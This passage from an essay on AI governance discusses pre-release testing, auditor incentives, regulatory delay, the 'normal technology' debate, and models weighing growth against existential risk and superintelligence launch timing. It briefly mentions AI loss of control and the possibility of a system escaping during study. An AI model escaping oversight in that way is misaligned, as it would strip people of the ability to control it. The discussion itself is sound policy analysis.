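The government could block the release of a model that failed. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly. If the most powerful systems came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, he would consider stricter measures.

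The comparison with aircraft is imperfect. Inspectors know what makes an aircraft fail because engineers have investigated a century of crashes, but nobody has similar experience with loss of control over AI. The FAA also depends on the companies it regulates. It left much of the safety assessment of the 737 MAX to Boeing's employees, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A power to block releases also puts few limits on what developers may do with a model they never release. Social Europe mentions that OpenAI paused work on an experimental model after it showed advanced hacking abilities, so a model can be dangerous before anyone applies to sell it.

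Governments could also misuse such a power. Amodei wants to confine it to the four dangers and add safeguards against political favoritism. His company, Anthropic, has reason to worry about misuse, because in 2026 the American government restricted access to some of its models over alleged security concerns, during a wider dispute about the conditions for using advanced AI.

Private evaluators, rather than officials, could test the models. In what Amodei calls a "regulatory markets" approach, the government licenses and inspects these evaluators, who can pay the salaries that good engineers expect and change their methods without waiting for a new law. But if developers choose and pay their own evaluator, they will tend to choose a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that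 later failed.

Better incentives can make audits more honest. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues changed how some factories got their pollution auditors. Instead of hiring their own, these factories were assigned auditors at random. The auditors received a fixed fee from a common fund and knew that others would recheck some of their readings. They were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. A government could assign AI evaluators in the same way, though rechecking whether a model might escape control is much harder than rechecking a chimney's emissions.

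Officials and citizens could also use AI to decide faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to build tools for forecasting, checking claims and negotiating, and to make sure governments can use them when events speed up. A study that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024 offers some evidence that such tools can help. Groups of British people discussed divisive political questions, and an AI system drafted statements of what they agreed on. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time.

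However, drafting seldom delays a law, and better summaries don't stop anyone from vetoing it. The same tools also help people who want to obstruct. In 2017, before chatbots could write convincingly, an American agency received 22 million public comments on its internet rules, and investigators later found that about 18 million were fake. Officials would also be taking advice from systems made by the companies they regulate.

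MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest starting early on questions that AI could suddenly make urgent, such as who may claim resources in space and what rights digital minds should have. At the pace they forecast, about seventy years of technological progress would happen in the seven years between the EU's proposal and its last high-risk deadline. Thinking about these questions now takes little effort, although the answers may go out of date.

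### When regulators delay the benefits

For technologies other than AI itself, Amodei worries more about regulators holding up progress than about them missing a danger. He expects AI to produce many more candidate drugs, and better ones. In America and Europe, a candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, partly because regulators assume that most don't work and many are unsafe. Without reform, he writes, AI will "jam or overload this system".

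Suppose an agency can review 50 drugs a year and starts to receive 150 a year. After three years, 300 will be waiting, and a company that applies then will wait six years for its turn. During those years, patients will die of diseases that someone already knows how to treat.

Amodei proposes that regulators decide now what evidence would convince them that a computer model can replace part of the usual testing, such as some animal experiments. They could then accept such models as soon as they work. He also wants them to prepare standards for trials that need fewer patients and for *surrogate endpoints*, which are early signs, such as a change in a blood test, used in place of a slow outcome, such as living longer.

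Narayanan and Kapoor describe a case that shows why regulators are cautious. The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. Regulators could guard against such mistakes by asking for simulations alongside ordinary trials for a few years, and dropping a trial stage only once the simulations had repeatedly predicted its results. This would save no time at first, which is a reason to start before the extra drugs arrive.

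### The case that institutions have time

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that technology will outrun institutions in the way Amodei fears. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning one like electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but over decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products, and spreading those products through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limits, so progress in the laboratory can be very fast while daily life changes slowly.

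Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity made little difference to productivity figures. Factory owners gained much from it only after redesigning their buildings around production lines and changing how they hired, trained and supervised workers. AI seemed to be following a similar course. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of prediction software in decisions about people, such as estimating who will commit another crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

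*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates the core of the argument, which is that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so companies, agencies and voters have many chances to shape the effects after a new model appears. The legal review site Jotwell notes that the normal-technology case against premature laws on superhuman AI does not extend to laws on existing harms, such as deepfakes.

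The most detailed reply to *AI as Normal Technology*, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, objects that the paper looked at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones set the pace of adoption. While hospitals were evaluating sepsis software, doctors started asking chatbots. In one study, 76 percent of doctors reported using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In another, the share of legal professionals who used AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. AI Futures Project considers AI companies, politicians and their staff, and the armed forces the three most important groups. The companies can use a new model as soon as it works, including to build the next one.

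Both sides' figures can be correct. The economics newsletter *AI anxiety* reports that fewer than one in five American business establishments use AI. A lawyer can try a chatbot in an afternoon, while a law firm that wants to reorganize around one has to change its staffing, fees and insurance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that slow early gains can't settle the dispute, because electricity had them too and still transformed the economy. People who expect rapid change also think that future AI systems, unlike dynamos, may solve their own deployment problems by learning on the job. *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly argues that effects that are gradual at first may not stay gradual.

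The argument from slow adoption is strongest for jobs, where lawmakers can watch the effects build up over years. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it is weakest for attacks. An attacker doesn't have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* they reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of the labor market but thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action. Their answer depends on whether defenders can keep up with attackers.

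They think defenders can if society invests in resilience, the strategy Wildavsky preferred. When early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, governments did not restrict access to computers. Companies fixed flaws faster and paid people to report new ones. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any human have been freely available for years, and defenders came to rely on them. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest defending against biological attacks by improving the screening of orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials more closely, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

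They think restricting access to AI models is a brittle alternative because it relies on a single barrier. Unlike enriched uranium, which is hard to make, AI can be built with widely known techniques, and they estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. A government that wanted to stop the spread would have to control more and more research, and if someone then found a cheaper way to train models, a society that had neglected its other defenses would suffer badly. They do see some value in a short delay, since having outsiders test a model before its release gives defenders time to prepare.

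Resilience offers less protection against a pandemic, whose deaths can't be reversed, than against an attack on hospital computers, which can be restored from backups. Amodei also thinks attackers have a strong advantage in biology. Resilience also depends on the same institutions that are said to be too slow, because it requires laws, funding for defenses, and coordination among agencies, schools, power companies and hospitals. That takes far more cooperation than giving a single order to a few AI companies. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this, and blame poor government for the neglect of resilience.

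Kapoor and Narayanan's tone has become more urgent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for the World Bank, Narayanan judged that on catastrophic risks "we have work to do but we're on track". *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which launches the pair's new research organization, STABL, expects adapting to advanced AI to take "dramatic institutional change" and calls resilience the most neglected defense. When they looked for federal action on resilience in May 2026, their example was a letter from members of Congress recommending better coordination on cyber risks.

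## Whether faster progress raises or lowers the total risk

Slowing technology down could lower or raise the total risk, depending on where the risk comes from. If laws and defenses lag behind technology, slower progress could give them time to catch up. But it also delays whatever might reduce the danger from inventions that already exist, such as nuclear weapons.

*State risk* builds up with the time people spend in a dangerous situation. While two countries keep nuclear missiles ready to launch, every year brings another chance of a disastrous false alarm, so the total risk is lower if they end the standoff in 20 years rather than 40. *Transition risk* comes from moving to a new situation. One example is the possibility that the first nuclear explosion would set the atmosphere on fire. That danger came from the test itself, so waiting ten years would have reduced it only if someone had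 used the time to check the calculation of whether this could happen.

The hazard rate makes it possible to add the two kinds together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, write the chance of surviving until time *t* as

S(*t*) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ δ(*s*) d*s*)

where δ(*s*) is the hazard rate at time *s*. The integral is the *cumulative risk*, which is all the yearly risks added up. For example, a hazard rate of 0.2 percent a year for a century gives a cumulative risk of 0.2, and *e* to the power −0.2 is about 82 percent.

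Suppose people have to pass through five stages of technology before they reach safety. Each stage lasts 20 years, carries a risk of 0.2 percent a year, and ends in a transition with a risk of 2 percent. Their chance of reaching safety is 0.998¹⁰⁰ × 0.98⁵, or about 74 percent. The table shows what happens if they pass through the stages twice as fast.

| Speed | Years in danger | Risk per transition | Chance of reaching safety |
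|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 2% | 74% |
| Double, with unchanged transitions | 50 | 2% | 82% |
| Double, with more dangerous transitions | 50 | 5% | 70% |

Doubling the speed removes 50 years of state risk, which is equivalent to lowering the risk of each transition by about 2 percentage points. Doubling the speed therefore lowers the total risk only if it raises the risk of each transition to less than about 4 percent.

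The example also assumes that the journey ends somewhere safe. If a new stage always follows the last, people who go twice as fast face ten transitions in a century instead of five. Even if each transition is no more dangerous than before, their chance of surviving the century falls from 74 to 67 percent. People who agree on all the numbers can therefore still disagree about speed if some are considering the next hundred years and others the whole journey.

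State risk has to be fairly large for the time saved to matter. Natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes are too rare. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate, based on humanity's long survival, that the chance of natural dangers causing human extinction is less than 1 in 870,000 a year. The case for hurrying therefore depends mostly on dangers that people have already created. In 2014 Bostrom thought even those dangers were small compared with the risk from the transition to advanced AI. *Superintelligence 27*, part of a reading guide to his book *Superintelligence*, gives this as a big reason he considered rapid progress in computer hardware undesirable.

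### Shorter exposure and richer societies

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with state risk alone. In their first model the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, *A*, and people pass through every level once. The cumulative risk is then

∫ δ(*A*) ÷ (speed at level *A*) d*A*

Each level's contribution to the total risk is its hazard rate divided by the speed at which people pass through it, so faster progress reduces that contribution. Life may still seem to get more dangerous, because people reach the riskier levels sooner, but they also leave them sooner.

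The benefit depends on whether the risk eventually falls fast enough. If it does, any acceleration raises the chance of lasting survival. If it doesn't, a catastrophe is eventually certain, and a temporary acceleration makes no difference. Stopping progress altogether also makes a catastrophe certain in this model, because people would face the same hazard rate forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might well be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the invention of nuclear weapons again, and if the past century repeated enough times, they would presumably not survive.

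However, the result holds only if everything that affects the risk speeds up together. Suppose new technology doubles the danger every 30 years, while safeguards such as laws, treaties and experience halve it every 20 years. Together, they halve the yearly risk every 60 years. If that risk starts at 0.4 percent, the chance of lasting survival is about 71 percent. If technology and safeguards both develop twice as fast, the chance rises to about 84 percent. But if only technology develops twice as fast, it doubles the danger every 15 years while safeguards still take 20 years to halve it, so the yearly risk grows until a catastrophe occurs.

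Writers from Ogburn to Tanny who complain that institutions lag worry about something like this last case. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge it with an example in which safety improves with calendar time and accelerating technology reduces the chance of survival to zero.

To study whether safety would keep up, they add an imaginary planner who decides for the whole world how much consumption to give up for safety. The sacrifice could take the form of a ban on a risky product, or of money spent on detecting pandemics. If technology would allow people to consume *A*, the planner lets them consume a share *x* of it. The hazard rate is

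δ = *k* × *A*ᵅ × *x*ᵝ

where *k* is a constant, α measures how much better technology adds to the danger, and β measures how well sacrifices reduce it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α. This means that people could always become safer by keeping their consumption steady and spending everything extra on safety.

At first people are poor and value extra consumption highly, so the planner gives up none of it for safety and the risk rises. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have a better future to lose, so the planner starts to give up some consumption for safety and the risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an *existential risk Kuznets curve*, after similar curves that economists have drawn for inequality and pollution. With faster growth, people reach the safer part of the curve sooner.

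Whether the risk falls fast enough depends on a number, γ (gamma), that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people consume more. When someone's consumption doubles, the value of another dollar falls by half if γ is 1 and by three quarters if γ is 2. In this model, people have a chance of surviving forever only if γ is greater than 1. Otherwise, they continue to value extra consumption too highly to spend enough on safety.

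Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulated the model with a γ of 1.5, starting in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They set the hazard rate at about 0.1 percent a year today and chose the other numbers so that it would begin to fall around 2050. With these settings, the chance of surviving from now on is about 65 percent. A sudden leap ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, but if the leap also brought an extra one-time risk of a little over 1 percent, that would cancel this small gain.

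The planner's sacrifices eventually become very large. In the long run of the simulation, technology would allow consumption to grow by 2 percent a year, but the planner limits growth to 0.8 percent and spends the rest on safety. By one estimate that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite, people spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of world output. They think this figure leaves out most of the relevant sacrifices, such as products that regulators have kept off the market. Low spending today could also be correct in their model, since the planner waits until people are richer to spend more. But they mention other researchers who argue that the real response is far from optimal, and they admit that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their conclusion.

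Rival states are one likely cause of such a failure. Suppose ten equal countries replace the planner, and each cares only about its own citizens. A country that pays for safety then gets only a tenth of the benefit. By a rough calculation with the simulation's numbers, the countries would start buying safety about 75 years later than the planner, when the yearly risk would be more than four times its peak under the planner. Economic growth would still make each country more willing to pay, but they would also need an agreement to share the cost.

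For transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years, so the total risk stays the same. If ζ is greater than 1, faster progress raises the total. In the five-stage example, the increase from 2 to 5 percent per transition corresponds to a ζ of about 2.3.

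A planner who responds to acceleration with stricter precautions can make it safe even at some values of ζ above 1. But this result depends on precautions that cover many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new viruses protects people from any number of laboratories, while each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say the model gives too much weight to shared precautions like sewage monitoring, and that the effect of speed on transition risk remains ambiguous.

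In a December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) ask which growth rate would minimize the total risk. They conclude that it is typically above zero and "may easily be high". In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they explain that when haste makes transitions worse, the safest rate may have an upper limit, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

This rules out a complete stop as the safest policy in their model, but it doesn't show that people should go faster than they do now. If haste worsens the transitions in the five-stage example as much as in the last row of the table, the safest speed is about 1.2 times the original, and moving at that speed raises the chance of survival by less than half a percentage point. If the state risk is 0.1 percent a year instead of 0.2, the safest speed is about an eighth slower than the original. Nobody has measured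 either the state risk or the effect of haste well enough to say whether the real world is moving faster or slower than the safest speed.

### Whether the danger is temporary

The argument for hurrying toward safety holds only if the future will be safer. People who expect this often say that humanity is in a *time of perils*, a dangerous period that will end if people survive it. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that anyone has given a strong reason to believe this, and has shown how much depends on it.

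Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 percent in every century, forever. On average, humanity will then survive four more centuries. Removing all the risk from the present century would raise the average to five. If the risk were 1 percent per century, doing the same would raise the average from 99 centuries to 100. Making one century perfectly safe adds one century in both cases, so it is no more valuable when the risk is higher.

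The result changes if the risk is 20 percent in this century and 0.01 percent in each later one. Removing this century's risk then raises the average length of humanity's future from 8,000 centuries to 10,000. So people who think the present risk is high have an overwhelming reason to reduce it only if they also think it will later fall steeply. Otherwise reducing it is still worthwhile, as saving a century of human life would be, but another danger will probably destroy humanity soon afterward.

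According to *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils but objects to the version Aschenbrenner published in 2020. That version attributes risk to consumption, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology. Without the link to consumption, Thorstad sees little reason to expect risk to fall.

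Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their later model answers this, because in it better technology directly raises the hazard rate. That does answer the objection about the cause of the risk, but the risk still falls only because they assume that spending can reduce danger faster than technology adds to it. This assumption seems reasonable for pandemics, where more money buys better detection and vaccines, but doubtful for a weapon with no defense, such as the bomb in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario.

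### How much risk the benefits are worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones assumes that AI could both speed up growth and kill everyone, and asks how large a risk people should accept. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by *g* a year, and each year of using it carries a chance δ of human extinction.

A further year of AI is worth the risk as long as

δ × *v*(*c*) ≤ *g*

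where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the average American, who consumes roughly $40,000 a year and whose year of life American policymakers would value at around $250,000. As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose and need extra consumption less. They should stop using the AI when *v* reaches *g* ÷ δ.

Suppose *g* is 10 percent and δ is 1 percent, so that people should stop when *v* reaches 10. If γ is 1, consumption would have to grow 55-fold before *v* reached 10, which would take 40 years and carry a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, consumption would have to rise by only 57 percent, which would take 4.5 years and carry a 4 percent chance of extinction. If δ is 2 percent, people should stop when *v* reaches 5. Americans' *v* is already above 5, so they should never start.

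Jones made up both values of δ, and no expert could say with confidence which was correct. When γ is 1 in his model, the small difference between them changes the result from 40 years of AI to none.

In a second model, people face the whole risk at once, when they adopt the AI. The table gives the largest risk of extinction they should accept.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited wealth at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
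|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only slightly more risk than fast growth does, because there is a limit to how much better off consumption can make anyone. Longer lives justify much more risk. Jones explains that they are "in the same units" as the risk, since people are risking years of life to gain more years of life.

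Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With a γ of 2 and unlimited wealth, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from about 7 to 3 percent if AI doesn't lengthen lives, because more of the future is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent, because future generations would live longer too.

The last figure depends on how Jones adds up lives. In his models, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse because it leaves nobody to rebuild, and Jones acknowledges that accounting for this view could lead to more caution.

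Speed plays little part in Jones's first model. The risk depends on how much growth people get from AI, and getting the same growth more slowly doesn't make it safer. Jones points out that safety research might make it best to wait. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model so that a pause can improve safety. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden reported that some pause was best in certain cases.

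The model also shows why rich and poor countries might disagree. With a γ of 2 and a δ of 2 percent, the average American should refuse the AI. A person with the same preferences who consumes half as much should accept it and use it until their consumption reaches about 86 percent of the American average. An extinction would kill both of them, but the model provides no way to choose between their preferences.

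### Waiting in order to learn

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) account for people learning over time how dangerous a technology is, which the other two models do not. They also study how fast the economy should adopt an existing invention, rather than how fast researchers should invent new ones.

In their model, each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have very harmful uses. If so, some industries that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. For example, schools might be unable to remove chatbots even after learning that they harm students.

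Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which the chance that such a disaster is coming starts at 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is still to come, to about 8 percent after 20 years and about 3 percent after 40. An industry should adopt the technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being unable to abandon it. Industries where misuse would do little damage should therefore adopt it first, and the most dangerous ones last.

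If misuse would do damage worth between one and five times an industry's output, and half of the industries could not switch back, full adoption should take about 40 years for a technology that improves by 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 years for one that improves by 3.8 percent. Faster improvement justifies more caution here because the technology's power to do harm grows along with its usefulness, and because a short delay loses little when most of the benefit lies far in the future. If misuse would do only small damage, adoption should be faster when the technology improves faster.

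Left alone, companies would adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. The wrong industries may also adopt it first. For example, a social media company could profit from disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. A tax on using the technology could slow adoption everywhere, but the rate would have to differ between industries to correct the order. Governments could also temporarily ban the technology in the industries where it is most dangerous and let less dangerous industries choose freely.

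The case for waiting depends on people learning as fast without using the technology as they would by using it, but Wildavsky argued that people discover faults mainly through use. If he is right, a country that keeps a technology out of every industry will know little more about it after 20 years. Acemoglu and Lensman recognize this, and suggest that trying the technology in a few industries might then be best. The disaster they model is also one that the economy survives. Gradual adoption limits the damage from a bad product, but it protects much less against a technology that a single user could use to cause a catastrophe.

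Their result is compatible with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, because a society could speed up research in general and still take decades to let the most dangerous inventions into schools, banks and power stations. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their work is not an argument against regulating the use of risky technology, since stricter regulation is one of the main ways growth lowers the risk in their model.

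### When to launch superintelligence

Some recent work applies the same reasoning to the launch of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The launch could go catastrophically wrong, but a superintelligence that worked as intended could protect people from other dangers. Delaying the launch gives researchers time to make it safer but leaves people exposed to those dangers for longer.

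Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, derived a rule for when to stop waiting. Let *p* be the chance that a launch today would be fatal, *r* the rate at which safety research reduces *p*, and *m* the yearly risk of extinction from everything else. Another year of waiting reduces the launch risk by *r* × *p*. It also costs a chance *m* of losing a future that would otherwise have had a chance 1 − *p* of going well. The two are equal when

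*p* = *m* ÷ (*m* + *r*)

People should wait to launch as long as another year's delay would lower the launch risk by more than the risk from other dangers during that year. If the launch risk falls by a tenth of its current value each year and the other dangers come to 0.1 percent a year, they should launch when the launch risk is down to about 1 percent, because waiting another year would then lower it by only about 0.1 percentage points.

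But a government that fears destruction in a nuclear war cares about its own survival, which may be much less secure than humanity's. If it puts its yearly risk of destruction at 1 percent, under the same rule it should launch once the launch risk falls to about 9 percent. Binder notes that publishing a safety technique could therefore backfire. If the technique cut the launch risk from 20 percent to 5, humanity should still wait, but the government would launch, perhaps before a more patient group that would have waited until the risk fell to 1 percent.

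Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts the ordinary deaths of people now alive as another danger of waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects a successful superintelligence to cure most of what kills them. He therefore compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette. If people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have 1,400 if it succeeded, launching immediately raises their average remaining lifespan unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97 percent.

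That calculation compares only launching now with never launching. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting for safety research, his rule is almost the same as Binder's, but the yearly risk is an average person's 2.5 percent chance of dying. The table applies both rules to a launch risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year.

| Whose survival counts | Yearly risk while waiting | Launch when the risk is down to | Years of waiting |
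|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity | 0.1% | 1% | 38 |
| A threatened government | 1% | 9% | 17 |
| People alive today | 2.5% | 19% | 9 |

The people in the last row accept 20 times as much risk as those in the first because they expect to die anyway, and because the row gives no weight to anyone not yet born. Someone who considers human extinction worse than eight billion separate deaths has no reason to accept the 19 percent risk. Bostrom left how to minimize existential risk for later work. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said that he would not defend the exclusive focus on existing people as the correct view.

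The paper still angered some readers. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström wrote that it mostly favors haste, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In Bostrom's model, older people should generally want an earlier launch than younger ones, but Häggström, who is 58, is more worried that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

Bostrom's more detailed models are more useful for deciding when to wait than how long. He expects safety research to speed up sharply once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then test the system itself instead of guessing what it will be like. He assumes very rapid progress for some weeks or months, slower but still fast progress for about a year, and diminishing returns after that. For many settings of the models, it is then best to develop the system quickly and pause for a few months or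 years before using it widely. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on the burst of progress, which is a guess, and on researchers being able to study such a system without it escaping or being stolen.

He also warns that a badly organized pause could do more harm than good. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programs. Computer hardware could keep improving during the pause, so AI would advance suddenly when the pause ended. He thinks the least troublesome pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions. This requires no treaty and ends when a competitor catches up. He estimated that the leading company was only a few months ahead.

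## Stronger policing and world governance

A danger that lasts for decades calls for something more durable than one company's pause, and it has to bind everyone. In his paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis, Bostrom considers four ways to protect civilization from an invention that would otherwise devastate it:

- restricting technological development
- changing people's motives, so that almost nobody wants to do the damage
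- policing that can stop any individual or small group before they act
- global governance that can bind states even where their security is at stake

Bostrom thinks only policing and governance could protect against such inventions in general. Halting technological development would mean ending invention nearly everywhere, and he counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. More ordinary precautions have gaps. Other scientists can rediscover a secret, governments can restrict access to uranium but hardly to glass and batteries, and the threat of prison doesn't deter someone willing to die.

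The table shows how far the other three remedies cover each of his types of vulnerability.

| Vulnerability | Changing motives | Policing individuals | Governing states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1: a few people can devastate civilization | Little help | Essential | Needed if some states won't police |
| Type 2a: powerful states have reason to attack | Could help a lot | Little help, possibly harmful | Essential |
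| Type 2b: many people each do slight damage | Helps in a narrow range of cases | Sometimes needed | Needed to stop states free-riding |
| Type 0: people don't know the technology is dangerous | No help | No help | Little help |

The last row follows from Bostrom's definition of Type 0, in which people would go ahead with the technology even if they coordinated perfectly. The worst Type 1 dangers would require both stronger policing and world governance. If one person could make a pathogen that kills billions, a single country without adequate policing would endanger all the others, even if it had rejected such policing to protect its citizens' privacy.

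Policing alone could make war between states more likely. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. The governance he has in mind could be quite narrow, though, since it would have to settle only the disputes that could devastate civilization. For the purposes of the hypothesis, one superpower strong enough to impose a solution in an emergency would be enough.

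### A camera around every neck

Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what extreme policing might look like. The name alludes to Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every cell. In this scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI software interprets the recordings in real time. If it detects something suspicious, a "freedom officer" looks at the video and can question the wearer, send a drone or call the police. The software blurs intimate body parts, and other officials watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other ways a government could use such a system.

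Bostrom writes that if monitoring one person for a year cost about $140, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 percent of world output. The $140 is a price at which the system would be affordable, not an estimate of its actual cost. For 8.3 billion people, the total would be about $1.16 trillion, just under 1 percent of today's output of roughly $120 trillion. In 2019, when he published the paper, monitoring everyone would have taken about 1.2 percent of output at market exchange rates, and less than 1 percent only after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. He thinks the system might save money by preventing so much ordinary crime.

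Whether $140 would be enough depends mostly on how often the software raises an alarm. Suppose an officer spends ten minutes on each alarm and works eight hours a day. If the software flags each person once a month, the system needs nearly 6 million officers on duty every day. If the software flags each person once a day, the system needs about 170 million. Even if the entire budget went to their pay, each would earn less than $7,000 a year.

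The police would also have to be extremely reliable. Suppose each of the roughly 8,000 people in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" tries once to release a pathogen that could kill billions. If the police stop 99.9 percent of attempts, their chance of stopping every one is about 0.03 percent. At 99.99 percent the chance is 45 percent, and at 99.999 percent it is 92 percent. If there are only about 80 dangerous people, as Deutsch guesses, stopping 99.9 percent of attempts would give the police a 92 percent chance of stopping them all.

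Police who can't watch everyone might instead lock up people who seem likely to attack. In the "easy nukes" scenario, Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With one plotter per million people, that would mean more than 800,000 innocent prisoners worldwide. Even this ratio would require a very accurate test. If the test wrongly flagged 1 percent of people, about 83 million innocent people would be imprisoned.

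Bostrom suggests that governments could build the surveillance system in advance and leave most of it switched off, because there may be no time to build it once such a danger appears. A laboratory might publish a harmless-looking result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it for mass murder. Building the system would take years, and a treaty could take decades.

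### Changing people instead of institutions

Tanny blamed the gap between power and wisdom on how slowly people mature. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu want to speed this up. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argue that human moral psychology evolved in small groups with simple tools. People care about their families and neighbors, but much less about strangers or the distant future. They feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent, and a thousand deaths move them far less than a thousand times as much as one. These habits mattered less when nobody could hurt people on the other side of the world.

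Persson and Savulescu add that harming is much easier than helping. Almost any driver could kill several people within a minute by steering into a crowd, but very few people get the chance to save as many. This asymmetry becomes more dangerous as technology makes everyone more powerful. They also doubt that democracies can deal with slow dangers such as climate change, because voters have the same biases as everyone else. They think moral education has improved people too slowly, so scientists should also look for drugs or genetic methods that strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They call this *moral enhancement*.

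Methods of moral enhancement barely exist. Early experiments suggested that the hormone oxytocin makes people more trusting, but a large replication published in 2020 found no overall effect, and other studies found that it can make people favor their own group. Persson and Savulescu acknowledge that the research is at an early stage and may not succeed in time. Another difficulty is that unenhanced people would have to decide who receives the treatment and what counts as an improvement.

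Bostrom thinks even a successful treatment would do little against lone attackers, because one remaining attacker may be enough. He estimates that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilization might cut the risk from Type 1 technologies by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows whether a future weapon would require one attacker or thousands. Halving the number of would-be attackers prevents a catastrophe only if the number required lies between the old total and the new one. Suppose the number required is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale where each step is ten times the last. Halving covers about 0.3 of a step, so if the possible numbers span three to six steps, the chance that halving makes the difference is 5 to 10 percent.

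This calculation leaves out policing. If the police stop 99.99 percent of attempts, halving the number of attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 raises the chance of stopping them all from 45 to 67 percent. Halving the police's failure rate would have the same effect. Improving people's motives therefore helps more when combined with good policing than it does alone.

For Type 2b dangers, Bostrom imagines that people who would once have committed a harmful act to save 1 percent of their income become altruistic enough to resist even when it would save them 2 percent. This helps only if the actual saving falls between those two figures. Changing motives seems most useful for Type 2a dangers, which may involve only a few governments. The "safe first strike" would be far less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Bostrom also acknowledges that slightly kinder populations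 might be more willing to support stronger institutions.

### The attempt to control the bomb

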